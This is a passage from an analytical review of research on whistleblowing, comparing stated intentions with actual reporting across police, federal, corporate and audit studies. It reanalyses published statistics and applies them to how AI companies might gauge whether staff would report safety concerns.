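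Several researchers have applied the theory of planned behaviour to reporting wrongdoing. Bjørkelo and Bye's *On the Appropriateness of Research Design* describes two examples. In a 2009 study, Park and Blenkinsopp asked 296 South Korean police officers how hard they would try to report wrongdoing to various people inside and outside the force. In a 1999 study, Ellis and Arieli asked Israeli military officers whether they would report three kinds of misconduct, such as a superior's false record of how long engines had run during drills. The table gives the correlation of each part of the theory with the intention to report.

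| | Police, reporting internally | Police, reporting externally | Military officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Subjective norm | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Perceived control | 0.28 | – | – |

In research on other behaviour, the subjective norm (what people think those around them would want) is usually the weakest of the three predictors. Among the police, though, it was a stronger predictor than attitude, and Ellis and Arieli also found it stronger overall. That makes sense, because colleagues may see reporting as a betrayal. A survey at an AI company that asks only about employees' own views would miss these perceived expectations, which are at least as informative. But neither study measured whether anyone reported anything.

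*A Psychological Process of Bureaucratic Whistleblowing* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2021) extended the model to actual reporting, using a 2010 survey of US federal employees. Employees had stronger intentions to report when they thought the consequences of reporting mattered, when people important to them supported it and when protection was available. Those with stronger intentions were more likely to have reported wrongdoing.

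This covers attitude, intention and action, but the intentions and the reports come from the same survey, so any reporting had already happened when employees stated their intentions. Some people who have reported a manager may say they would do it again because they now see themselves as people who report, while others may have learned never to repeat it. In a study of bank employees that Bjørkelo and Bye cite, those who had blown the whistle before had weaker intentions to report in a new scenario (r = −0.20). The correlation between intention and past reporting could therefore be higher or lower than the correlation between intention and future reporting, which is the one an employer or regulator needs.

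In a more recent study, *Employee Attitudes and Intentions Towards Whistleblowing in Estonia*, Puh and Tõkke (2024) used the theory to analyse a survey of 8,031 employees but deliberately left out behaviour. They found that employees with access to secure reporting channels had stronger intentions to report, but their data can't show whether those employees report more.

### Whether the same factors predict intentions and acts

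Research on intentions would still be useful for designing reporting systems if the same factors led people to say they would report and to actually report. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) tested this by pooling 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 participants. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to acts. For example, people who faced a threat of retaliation had weaker intentions to report, but the threat had no clear relation to whether people had reported.

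Only two of the studies reviewed had measured both intentions to report and actual reporting, and the average correlation was 0.05. Taken at face value, this means intentions explain 0.25% of the variance in reporting. One study asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague for stealing French fries or giving them away, and whether they had reported anyone for it in the past year. It found a correlation of 0.18, so the correlation in the other study must have been below 0.05.

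Bjørkelo and Bye think these figures probably understate the link. Like the federal employees surveyed, the fast-food workers stated their intentions after any reporting had taken place, and some may have suffered for reporting.

Measuring reporting as a yes-or-no outcome also lowers its correlation with stated intention. Suppose each person has a level of readiness to report that correlates with their stated intention at 0.30, and only people above a threshold report. If both quantities follow a bell curve and 40% of people are above the threshold, the correlation between intention and reporting is about 0.24. If only 9% are above it, as in the Dutch experiment, the correlation is about 0.17. An intention moderately related to readiness can therefore look like a weak predictor when few people report.

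The timing of the questions may also explain why threats of retaliation seemed to affect only intentions. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near, described by Bjørkelo and Bye, employees rated how likely they thought retaliation would be if they reported something, then said whether they had observed and reported wrongdoing in the past year. People who had reported outside the organisation thought retaliation most likely, followed by observers who had stayed silent, then by those who had reported only internally. Those who had gone outside may have reported despite expecting retaliation, or they may have expected little and then experienced it. The study can't show which, because it asked about their expectations only after they had reported.

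Job satisfaction was unrelated to intentions to report wrongdoing (r = −0.01), but people who had reported it were somewhat more satisfied with their jobs than those who had stayed silent (r = 0.19). Satisfied employees may be more willing to speak up. Employees may also have become more satisfied because someone fixed the problem, or those who suffered for reporting may have left before the survey.

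The finding that actual reporting is harder to predict than intentions to report rests on weak evidence, because each of the meta-analysis's main results for actual whistleblowing comes from only two to six studies, as Fischer and Gollwitzer note. A study of police by Rothwell and Baldwin, which Bjørkelo and Bye also describe, gives the finding some independent support. Officers in teams with a climate of friendship differed from other officers in how willing they said they were to report misconduct, but not in how often they had reported it.

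### Employees who saw fraud and employees who imagined it

The studies in the meta-analysis used different questions and kinds of participants, which could itself make intentions and acts look different. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, measured both in one survey of 1,416 employees of private companies with at least 100 staff, split almost evenly between China, Germany and Russia. Participants said whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Those who had then said whether they reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). After Oelrich removed people who skipped these questions, the sample included 233 people who had faced a real decision and 935 who had considered a hypothetical one.

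To put both groups on one scale, Oelrich coded real reports as 5 and silence as 1. The average was 2.70 for real decisions and 3.35 for hypothetical ones, and Oelrich concluded that people intend to report more often than they do. The share who reported, p, follows from the first average:

1 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 2.70, so p = 0.425

This means that 99 of the 233 observers, or about 42%, said they had reported the crime.

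The average of 3.35 doesn't show what share of people said they would report, because many chose the middle of the scale. Oelrich's analyses include 906 people from the hypothetical group, 581 when the undecided are left out, and 229 when only the two extreme answers are kept. So about 36% were undecided and 25% chose an extreme. For the average to be 3.35, between about 37% and 50% must have said they were "rather likely" or "very likely" to report. How this compares with the 42% who did report depends on what the undecided would have done. The table assumes that everyone who leaned towards or against reporting would have acted accordingly.

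| If the undecided people | Hypothetical group who would report | Real observers who reported |
|---|---|---|
| All stayed silent | 37–50% | 42% |
| Split in the same proportions as the rest | 58–79% | 42% |
| All reported | 73–86% | 42% |

If undecided people stay silent, employees' stated intentions roughly matched actual reporting on average. In the experiments, by contrast, almost everyone expected to do the right thing. Employees may know their workplaces well enough to be realistic, and they can express doubt on a scale with a middle option. However, the 42% is self-reported. Some silent observers may have claimed to have reported, or avoided the subject by saying they had never suspected anything.

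### Whether people underestimate fear

Oelrich's main conclusion is that the same factors seemed to matter for real and hypothetical reporting decisions, but people who imagined the decision appeared to underestimate how much. A one-point increase in fear of retaliation, on a five-point scale, was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in real reporting but only 0.08 in intentions. Compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, were associated with more reporting, and this effect also looked larger for real decisions.

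Part of this difference comes from the coding. Real decisions were coded as either 1 or 5, so they varied more (standard deviation 1.98) than the hypothetical answers (1.14). The same influence produces a larger coefficient when the outcome varies more. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of its outcome gives a fairer comparison.

| | Real, as published | Hypothetical, as published | Real, adjusted | Hypothetical, adjusted |
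|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Compliance measures | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

After the adjustment, fear matters about twice as much in real decisions, rather than four times, and the difference could now be due to chance. The difference for compliance measures nearly disappears.

Oelrich also ran logistic models, which predict a yes-or-no outcome and so avoid the problem of spread. In real decisions, each extra point of fear was associated with about 33% lower odds of reporting. In the hypothetical group, it was associated with 10% lower odds when Oelrich left out only the undecided, and 30% lower odds among people who gave one of the two extreme answers. Only the 10% figure differs significantly from the result for real decisions. Compliance measures had a slightly larger effect in the hypothetical group than in the real one, the reverse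 of the linear results, though that difference could be due to chance.

A further check, which fitted a separate model to each group, did find that fear had a larger effect in real decisions. People probably do underestimate how much fear will affect them, but by less than the headline figures suggest. There is little sign that they misjudge the effect of compliance measures.

Memory could also explain some of the difference. Oelrich asked real observers after the event what they had feared before deciding. Someone who kept quiet has a reason to remember being afraid, since fear is a better excuse than indifference. That would strengthen the link between fear and silence among real observers without affecting the hypothetical group. It might also partly explain why Oelrich found a stronger effect of fear on acts while the earlier meta-analysis found one only on intentions, as the 1984 study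 had asked people about their current expectations rather than their past fears.

The two groups also consist of different people. Oelrich reports no significant differences in their characteristics, but the paper's correlation table shows that the hypothetical group included slightly more women (r = 0.11) and reported slightly fewer compliance measures at work (r = −0.07). A more serious difference is that the real observers worked at companies where they had come across something suspicious, and those companies may also have treated people who reported it worse. The real cases may also have been less clear-cut, since a suspicion of fraud leaves more room for doubt than an imagined case does.

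Oelrich concludes that researchers can study intentions when data on behaviour are hard to get, as long as they are careful about the size of the effects. That is a reasonable way to find out which conditions encourage reporting. Fear and compliance measures had effects in the same direction in both groups, and a company could sensibly use a survey to find out whether its staff are afraid. But no one in the study gave both a hypothetical answer and a real one. If an employee says she is "very likely" to report fraud, Oelrich's results don't show how much more likely she is to do so than an undecided colleague.

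### Following the same people from answer to act

To test whether stated willingness predicts reporting, researchers would have to ask employees about their intentions, wait for some of them to see a problem, and find out who reported it. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had done this. In August 2012 they looked at 40 papers that had cited the 2005 meta-analysis. Fifteen studied whistleblowing intentions and eight studied actual whistleblowing, including one that covered both, but none examined how the two were related. More than a decade later, Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of no study that had measured possible predictors before anyone knew who would become a whistleblower.

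In a 1984 experiment, Brabeck gave 32 students a test of moral reasoning, then had them read articles by a professor that contained deliberate errors, and recorded who pointed these out to the researcher. Students with more developed moral reasoning were more likely to do so. The experiment comes close to comparing stated willingness with actual reporting because it recorded a real act after the measurement. But a test of moral reasoning doesn't measure stated intentions, and pointing out a mistake in an article is very different from accusing an employer. The small sample also makes the result very uncertain.

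The voting studies described earlier could compare people's answers with what they did because officials record who votes. Nobody keeps a list of employees who saw a problem and said nothing, so researchers have to rely on people to admit it. They must also link each person's two sets of answers, which makes it harder to promise anonymity. Even finding whistleblowers is slow. Oelrich cites a study that took four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

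Such a study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85 employees who have seen a serious problem. If 5% of employees see one in a given year, the study has to follow about 1,700 people for a year, or about 3,900 to detect a correlation of 0.2. These figures assume that everyone answers both surveys honestly and nobody leaves, but employees who reported something and suffered for it are among the most likely to leave.

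It is also unclear how long researchers should wait before checking whether people who said they would report did so. Bjørkelo and Bye point out that someone may intend to report for months while looking for the right moment, but that a threat to their job could change their mind within days. They also expect an intention formed after seeing real wrongdoing to predict reporting better than an answer about an imagined case. If so, a company could learn more by asking people soon after an incident than by surveying everyone once a year, although some of them would already have decided to keep quiet and might not want to say so.

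Researchers could run a cheaper version in a laboratory. They could ask students what they would do about various kinds of misconduct, hiding the relevant question among many others. Weeks later, they could invite the same students to an apparently unrelated study in which an experimenter makes an unethical request. This would show whether the students who said they would report the experimenter were the ones who did. However, the students would have little to lose, and asking them the question could change what some of them do.

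## Which professed values distinguish people who report

Nobody has measured employees' values and then waited to see who reports a problem. The next best evidence comes from comparing people who saw a problem and reported it with people who saw one and kept quiet. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) made a large comparison of this kind in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*. Their results are probably the best case for taking professed values seriously, because a moral value had a larger effect than anything else they measured.

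### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

Dungan and colleagues used a 2010 survey that was sent to 71,970 US federal employees and answered by 42,020. Of the respondents, 3,770 said they had personally seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had told a supervisor, an inspector general or someone else able to act, and 1,312 had told nobody. The researchers left out 93 people who didn't answer and 601 who had told only family, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other". The reporting rate was 57% among the people analysed, or 48% if all 601 count as not reporting.

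About 60% of the problems involved waste, such as a badly managed programme, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. Many were still serious, with 35% costing more than $100,000.

The survey contained 147 questions that might help predict reporting. Dungan and colleagues grouped together questions that people tended to answer similarly. This produced 14 factors, two of which they classed as moral.

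One measure, "concern for others", averages five answers, including how far people agreed that "making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements" and that they would defend the rights of others even if they were ridiculed for it. The other, "loyalty", averages five answers about what would influence someone deciding whether to report a problem tomorrow: getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation, setting off other investigations, damaging relations with co-workers and seeming disloyal.

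Concern for others predicted reporting better than loyalty did. The compatibility principle implies the opposite, because the loyalty questions are about reporting. Loyalty is closer to an attitude towards reporting, while concern for others is mostly a value in the sense used earlier, since it applies across situations.

The table shows some of the results. An asterisk marks those that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.05). The first column of figures gives the change in stated willingness to report, in standard deviations, when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The other columns give odds ratios for a one-point rise on the factor's scale. All figures hold the other 13 factors constant.

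| Factor | Stated willingness to report | Odds of having reported | Odds of using only internal channels, among those who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.12* | 1.32* | 0.88 |
| Loyalty | −0.19* | 0.88* | 1.05 |
| Fear of reprisal | −0.07* | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Importance of protection and anonymity | −0.03 | 0.85* | 1.07 |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 0.01 | 0.83* | 1.01 |
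| Seeing the agency as fair | −0.02 | 1.13* | 1.17* |
| Training in how to report | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.12* |

Each extra point of concern for others raised the odds of having reported by 32%, the largest of the 14 effects. Each extra point of loyalty lowered the odds by 12%. Fear of reprisal was associated with weaker stated willingness to report but had no detectable relation to whether people had reported.

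In Dungan and colleagues' *Supplementary Material*, concern for others still predicts reporting after adjusting for employees' rank, education and length of service, for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing, or for all of these, with an odds ratio between 1.30 and 1.34. The result for loyalty is less certain, since it could plausibly be due to chance once the analysis includes the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing (p = 0.09).

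Among people who reported, values did not predict who went outside their agency. Those who saw the agency as fair, or who said it had trained them in how to report, were more likely to use only internal channels. Fair treatment and training may keep complaints inside the agency. But 272 of the 359 people who went outside had also reported internally, and some of them may have come to see the agency as unfair because it ignored them.

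### A large effect among small ones

The largest of 14 effects can still be a small one. The statistical model behind the odds ratios treats each person as having an unobserved tendency to report, part of which is random with a variance of about 3.29. One point of concern for others adds 0.28 to this tendency (the natural logarithm of 1.32), and the standard deviation of concern for others is 0.91. The share of variance it explains is therefore:

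(0.28 × 0.91)² ÷ [(0.28 × 0.91)² + 3.29] ≈ 0.02

Concern for others accounts for about 2% of the variance in people's tendency to report, beyond what the other factors explain, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. With more than 3,000 people in the analysis, an effect of this size is easy to distinguish from chance, but it would not help much to predict which observers will report.

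The 2% may be too low. Concern for others correlates with some of the factors the analysis holds constant, particularly job satisfaction (r = 0.34), and some of its effect may work through them. The comparison also includes only people who had already decided that what they saw was illegal or wasteful. If people who care more about the public are quicker to notice waste or call it wrong, the comparison misses that effect of their values.

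### Whether the values came before the report

Employees described their values after they had reported a concern or kept quiet. Someone who went over a manager's head has good reason to agree that they would risk ridicule to defend others, since they may have just done so. Someone who said nothing may prefer to explain their silence as loyalty to colleagues. Either tendency would produce a link between values and reporting even if the values had no effect on the decision.

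The order of the questions offers a little protection against this. According to *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023), which uses the same survey, employees answered the hypothetical questions about whistleblowing before the ones about what they had actually done. So the survey had not yet reminded them of their own reports, though they presumably remembered them anyway.

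Dungan and colleagues tried to address the problem in a second study of 150 US workers recruited online. The workers answered one question about each of the 14 factors before saying how likely they would be to report a co-worker, a supervisor, a more senior supervisor or a contractor. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors. An increase of one standard deviation in concern for others was associated with an increase of 0.29 standard deviations in willingness to report, while the same increase in loyalty was associated with a decrease of 0.41 standard deviations.

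The second study fixes the order but doesn't measure behaviour, because nobody in it had a real decision to make. The participants may also have guessed that they would be asked about whistleblowing. Dungan and colleagues write that participants didn't know this, but according to the supplement, they had already answered questions about whether their company had taught them their rights if they disclosed wrongdoing, about retaliation, and about seeming disloyal.

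Participants in the second study also rated how much each factor would affect whether someone at their company reported. Protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and the company's fairness ranked highest, while concern for others ranked ninth and loyalty eleventh. People may therefore underrate how much values matter, at least to whether their colleagues would say in a survey that they would report.

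### Averages that don't fit their scales

Some of the averages Dungan and colleagues report for the federal survey are hard to believe. Concern for others averages 2.32 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which suggests that federal employees on average disagree with statements about caring for the public. But the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which ran the survey, found that 87.3% of employees rated being able to serve the public as important, and that question is one of the five used to calculate the average.

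If the scale ran the other way, the main result would be reversed, and people who cared less would have reported more. The supplement lists the wording of every question but not the number given to each answer, so it doesn't show which way the scale ran.

The correlations between the factors make a simple reversal unlikely. Employees who saw their agency as fair were less afraid of reprisal (r = −0.30) and had more concern for others (r = 0.18). If the agreement scales were reversed and the fear scale wasn't, fairness and fear scores would rise together.

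A reversed scale also wouldn't explain the printed average for the importance of protection and anonymity, which is 3.25 out of 5. One of the questions behind that factor is about keeping the reporter's identity confidential, and the percentages for each answer in the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) imply an average of about 4.2 for it. Reversing the scale would change 3.25 to 2.75, which is even further from 4.2. More likely, the table contains errors, perhaps with some averages printed beside the wrong factors.

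The direction of the main result is probably right, because the odds ratios don't depend on the averages and the second study found the same pattern for stated willingness in new data. The estimate that concern for others explains 2% of the variance is less secure because it uses a standard deviation from the same table, but even the largest one in the table (1.25) would raise the estimate only to just under 4%. The survey data are public, so another researcher could check all of this.

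### Personality and moral identity

Measuring people before they decide avoids the problem of hindsight. In *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) gave 724 people a personality questionnaire and, a week later, asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and sending patients home very early. Participants chose whether to report this to someone able to act and, if so, whether to do it inside or outside the hospital.

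The questionnaire measured six broad traits. Fischer and Gollwitzer expected Honesty-Humility to matter most, because people who score high on it tend to be fair and sincere even when they could get away with exploiting others. Together, the six traits explained 3% of the variance in the decision to disclose. The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 1.30, with a plausible range of 0.90 to 1.88, which includes no effect (1.00).

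Both this result and that of the federal survey, where a moral value clearly mattered, are compatible with a small positive effect. The two estimates are almost the same size (1.30 and 1.32), though a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. The federal analysis had over four times as many people, so it could detect an effect that a smaller study might easily miss.

Participants' judgement of the hospital's conduct predicted their decision somewhat better. Those who thought the conduct more wrong were more likely to disclose it (r = 0.20, or 4% of the variance). This fits the compatibility principle, since the judgement concerned the particular practice. An AI company may learn more by asking staff how wrong it would be to release a model after a failed evaluation than by asking whether they are honest people.

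Fischer and Gollwitzer found that each extra point of the personality trait Honesty-Humility raised the odds of choosing an internal channel over an external one by 57%. In the federal survey, values made no clear difference to this choice. Honesty-Humility is a different trait from concern for others. Participants in the hospital study also had to choose one channel, whereas most of the federal employees who reported externally had used both.

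Nobody in the hospital study had anything to lose by reporting, so the results may not apply to people who do. Honesty-Humility did predict reporting in Bartuli and colleagues' game, where reporting cost real money. Personality may matter more when people lose something by reporting, because selfish people otherwise have no reason to stay silent, but one game is weak evidence for that.

*Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) gives a broader estimate. Across 111 studies, moral identity correlated with moral behaviour at 0.22, explaining about 5% of the variance. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Researchers often measure it by listing traits such as fairness, honesty and compassion, then asking people how much they want to have them. Of the measures in this section, moral identity is probably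 the closest to what AI staff express when they say that safety is part of who they are.

Some of the correlation between moral identity and behaviour arises because people describe both their morals and their conduct favourably. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-report and 0.21 in those where someone else observed or described the behaviour. The difference is modest, so moral identity does seem to predict how people act, but no better than other psychological measures do. Most of the behaviour in these studies also carried far less risk than reporting an employer.

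Skill in moral reasoning is a less reliable guide. Better moral reasoners reported more in Brabeck's small student experiment, but Miceli, Dozier and Near found the opposite in a 1991 field experiment on data fudging. Dungan and colleagues note that the field experiment measured actual decisions to report. People can reason well about right and wrong without being committed to doing right, and the skill may also help them find reasons to stay out of trouble. These conflicting results are a reason not to assume that staff who write thoughtfully about ethics will be the ones who report.

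### Devotion to the organisation's mission

Loyalty and fairness can conflict when someone decides whether to report a colleague. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies, which found that people who put fairness ahead of loyalty were more willing to report. Prompting people to favour fairness also increased actual reporting in an online marketplace. This is better evidence that values affect the decision than a survey can give, although reporting a stranger online carries little personal risk.

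Other research suggests that loyalty can encourage reporting. In a 2016 study by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman that Dungan and colleagues cite, reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical conduct within it. A loyal member may want to rescue the group from its own mistakes. The findings disagree partly because "loyalty" can refer to different things. The federal survey's questions are about harm to colleagues and to the agency's reputation, so they cover the wish to protect the group but not the wish to put things right.

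The effect of loyalty also depends on who would be reported. In the federal survey, loyalty reduced willingness to report a supervisor more than twice as much as willingness to report a contractor (−0.33 and −0.14). Bergemann and Aven found a similar pattern with a question about teamwork. Employees in close-knit work groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a group member but more likely to report an outsider, perhaps because they expected their colleagues to back them. The pattern held for actual and hypothetical reports, and in a separate experiment.

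*Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (1994) gives another reason to expect that loyalty can both encourage and discourage reporting. It found that employees with moderate commitment to their organisation intended to report more strongly than those with little or a great deal. Employees with little commitment may not care enough to fix the organisation, while the most committed may not want to hurt it or may struggle to believe it has done wrong.

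This is a particular difficulty for AI companies whose staff believe in the mission. Suppose Maya joined her employer because she thinks it is more careful than its rivals and that the world will be safer if it leads the field. She would score high on concern for others. But she might also believe that a delayed release or a public scandal would help a less careful company, so her concern would give her a reason to keep quiet that someone who disliked the company would not have.

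The federal survey also doesn't fully separate loyalty from concern for others. One of its five questions on concern for others asks whether people would make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing could express either loyalty or a commitment to the greater good, but they kept the question because people answered it much as they answered the others. Government employees may see no difference between the good of the agency and the good of the public until something goes wrong.

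The two factors were almost unrelated (r = −0.09), so a person can score high on both. Someone one point above average on each would have odds of reporting about 16% higher than average (1.32 × 0.88 ≈ 1.16), half the increase associated with concern for others alone. A survey that measured AI staff's commitment to safety but not their loyalty to colleagues would miss the factor associated with lower odds of reporting.

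If Maya thinks escalating a concern serves the mission, her devotion to the company could make her more likely to escalate it. It would probably also make her more likely to start with the head of research than with a journalist. Her employer would learn more by asking whether she thinks a report would help or harm the mission than by asking how much she believes in the mission.

### Why fear predicts silence in some studies and not others

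The federal survey found no link between fear of reprisal and actual reporting, whereas Oelrich found that fear affected real decisions more than hypothetical ones. Both relied on employees' self-reports, so the findings don't differ simply because one study measured what employees said and the other measured what they did.

A likely reason for the difference is that the two studies asked about fears at different times. Oelrich asked about past fears, which silent observers may have exaggerated. The federal survey asked everyone what would worry them if they saw a problem tomorrow, and by then some of those who had reported knew from experience what could happen. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's report, about 43% of those who reported said they had been identified as the source, and 22% of these said they had suffered an actual reprisal. If the people who reported were less afraid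 at first but became more afraid afterwards, the two groups could look equally fearful in the survey. If both errors occurred, Oelrich overstated the effect of fear, the federal survey understated it, and the true effect lies somewhere in between.

The federal analysis also divides fear among several factors. Fear of reprisal correlated with loyalty (0.67) and with the importance of protection and anonymity (0.36). Because the analysis holds those constant, its estimate of the effect of fear compares only people who are equally worried about their colleagues and equally keen on protection. Wanting protection from reprisal is itself a sign of fear, and people who placed more importance on protection were less likely to have reported (odds ratio 0.85).

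The kind of reprisal may matter too. The seven questions in the fear factor cover promotions, awards, training, appraisals, favours, tolerance of small mistakes and any other retaliation. A question about being suspended, demoted or fired is in the full list but not among the seven. Oelrich studied private companies, where workers may have less job security than US federal employees. Oelrich also asked about serious economic crimes, while most of the federal cases involved waste.

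The federal survey also doesn't firmly show that fear affects stated willingness to report but not actual reporting. Fear had only a small effect on stated willingness, and an effect of the same size on actual reporting would mean an odds ratio of about 0.9, which is at the edge of the range the data allow (0.90 to 1.11).

Finally, fear of reprisal can deter nearly everyone without distinguishing those who report from those who don't. In the Board's report, 62% of employees said protection from reprisal was important in encouraging them to report. This figure seems to be a misprint, because the published answers to that question add up to only 77%, while those to similar questions add up to 100%. Adding the missing answers to the "somewhat important" category, printed as an implausible 2.5%, gives about 85%. If most observers want protection and don't think they have it, fear could lower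 the reporting rate across the whole workforce, but differences in fear would still do little to predict which observers will speak up.

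## How rewards, retaliation and reporting channels change who reports: evidence from finance

Bergemann and Aven note that most whistleblowing researchers assume people report wrongdoing to help others but also consider how reporting could harm them. Finance is a good field for studying these personal consequences because US law rewards some people who expose fraud, employers often punish them, and lawsuits and news reports document both.

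### Weighing a report

A simple model compares what an employee expects to achieve or gain by reporting with what they expect to lose. They report if:

s × V + q × R > p × L

V is the most money the employee would give up to have the problem fixed, and s is the chance that a report would get it fixed. R is the size of any reward, and q is the chance of receiving it. L is the loss from retaliation, including lost pay and friends, and p is the chance of retaliation. A stated ethical commitment is at best a sign that V is high.

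Suppose Nadia and Paul are accountants at the same bank and discover the same fraud. Each would give up $200,000 to see it stopped and thinks a report has a 50% chance of stopping it, so reporting is worth an expected $100,000 to each of them. Each also thinks that reporting carries a 30% chance of being fired. Being fired would cost Nadia $150,000, because she could soon find another job, and Paul $500,000, because his visa depends on the bank. The table uses these invented numbers and then changes Paul's situation in three ways.

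| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, no reward | $100,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| Paul, no reward | $100,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Paul, with a 5% chance of a $2 million reward | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Paul, with retaliation half as likely | $100,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| Paul, with a channel that has an 80% chance of stopping the fraud | $160,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

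Nadia and Paul are equally committed, but without a reward only Nadia reports. She would still report if stopping the fraud were worth only $100,000 to her, half of what it is worth to Paul. In that case, a survey that ranked them by commitment would put Paul first, even though he stays silent. Any of the three changes would get Paul to report without altering his values.

Few people make this calculation, and some would refuse to assign a monetary value to their conscience. But the model weighs outcomes in the same way as the attitude formula in the theory of planned behaviour, so a question about reporting a particular fraud can capture downsides of reporting that a question about values misses.

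### Who exposed large corporate frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposes fraud, starting with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the US between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

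The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%.

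Even so, 17% is low. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, so in most cases people inside the company probably knew but someone else exposed the fraud. Some of those employees may have complained internally without success or secretly tipped off a journalist, which the researchers could not always detect.

Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, 37% hid their identity, according to the main analysis (45% in the introduction). Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 (82%) reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many moved to another industry or town, and many told reporters they wouldn't do it again. Dyck and colleagues note that people who expected even worse treatment probably stayed silent, so these cases may understate what a typical employee would face.

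Ethical commitment wasn't the only possible motive. About six of the 17 may have wanted to avoid legal liability for their own part in the fraud. About five had sued for wrongful dismissal. It is unclear whether they were fired for raising the problem internally or reported it in revenge for being fired.

### Paying people who expose fraud against the government

The False Claims Act lets individuals sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it, and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries. Three whistleblowers in their sample had already received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after cases that took five to ten years.

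The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for two possible explanations other than money. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, and healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives do. Healthcare also had a smaller share of weak lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false accusations.

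However, the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed seven to nine. Healthcare may also attract people who care more about the public, and adjusting for regulation wouldn't fully remove that difference. The journal version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), still concludes that money helps explain why employees blow the whistle. The evidence supports that, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

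The known cases seem to be a small part of the total. Bergemann and Aven cite a 2013 estimate by the same researchers that 13% of US companies engage in fraud. At that rate, about 310 of the roughly 2,400 large US companies in 1999 would have been committing fraud, whereas the earlier study found only 216 cases over nine years. The two figures may not define fraud in the same way, but it seems that many frauds never reach the courts or the newspapers, and nobody can say how many employees knew about them.

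### Auditors' intentions and auditors' acts

Most studies of whether accountants and auditors report wrongdoing measure what they say they would do. For example, *Whistleblowing Intentions among Public Accountants in Indonesia*, by Latan, Ringle and Jabbour, surveyed 256 accountants at audit firms. Accountants had stronger intentions to report if they viewed whistleblowing more favourably, felt more able to do it or felt more responsible for doing it. Those with a stronger "independence commitment", meaning a belief that auditors should be independent of their clients and that the rules on this should be binding, also had stronger intentions. Accountants who expected reporting to harm them more had weaker intentions. Earlier surveys had conflicting results on several of these links, including the last.

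In the lawsuits, half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Exposing a fraud also didn't clearly help auditors win new clients. An auditor who sincerely believes in independence can therefore still have a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. By then, a new auditing standard had given auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shown them what could happen if they missed one. Auditors' ethics are unlikely to have improved enough in a few years to explain the rise. Auditors exposed only about 16 of the frauds in the whole period, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the rise is what we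 would expect from the model if staying silent became riskier.

### What the SEC pays for

In 2010, Congress created a reward programme for people who report violations of securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2025, it awarded over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). So about one in seven people who received a decision got an award.

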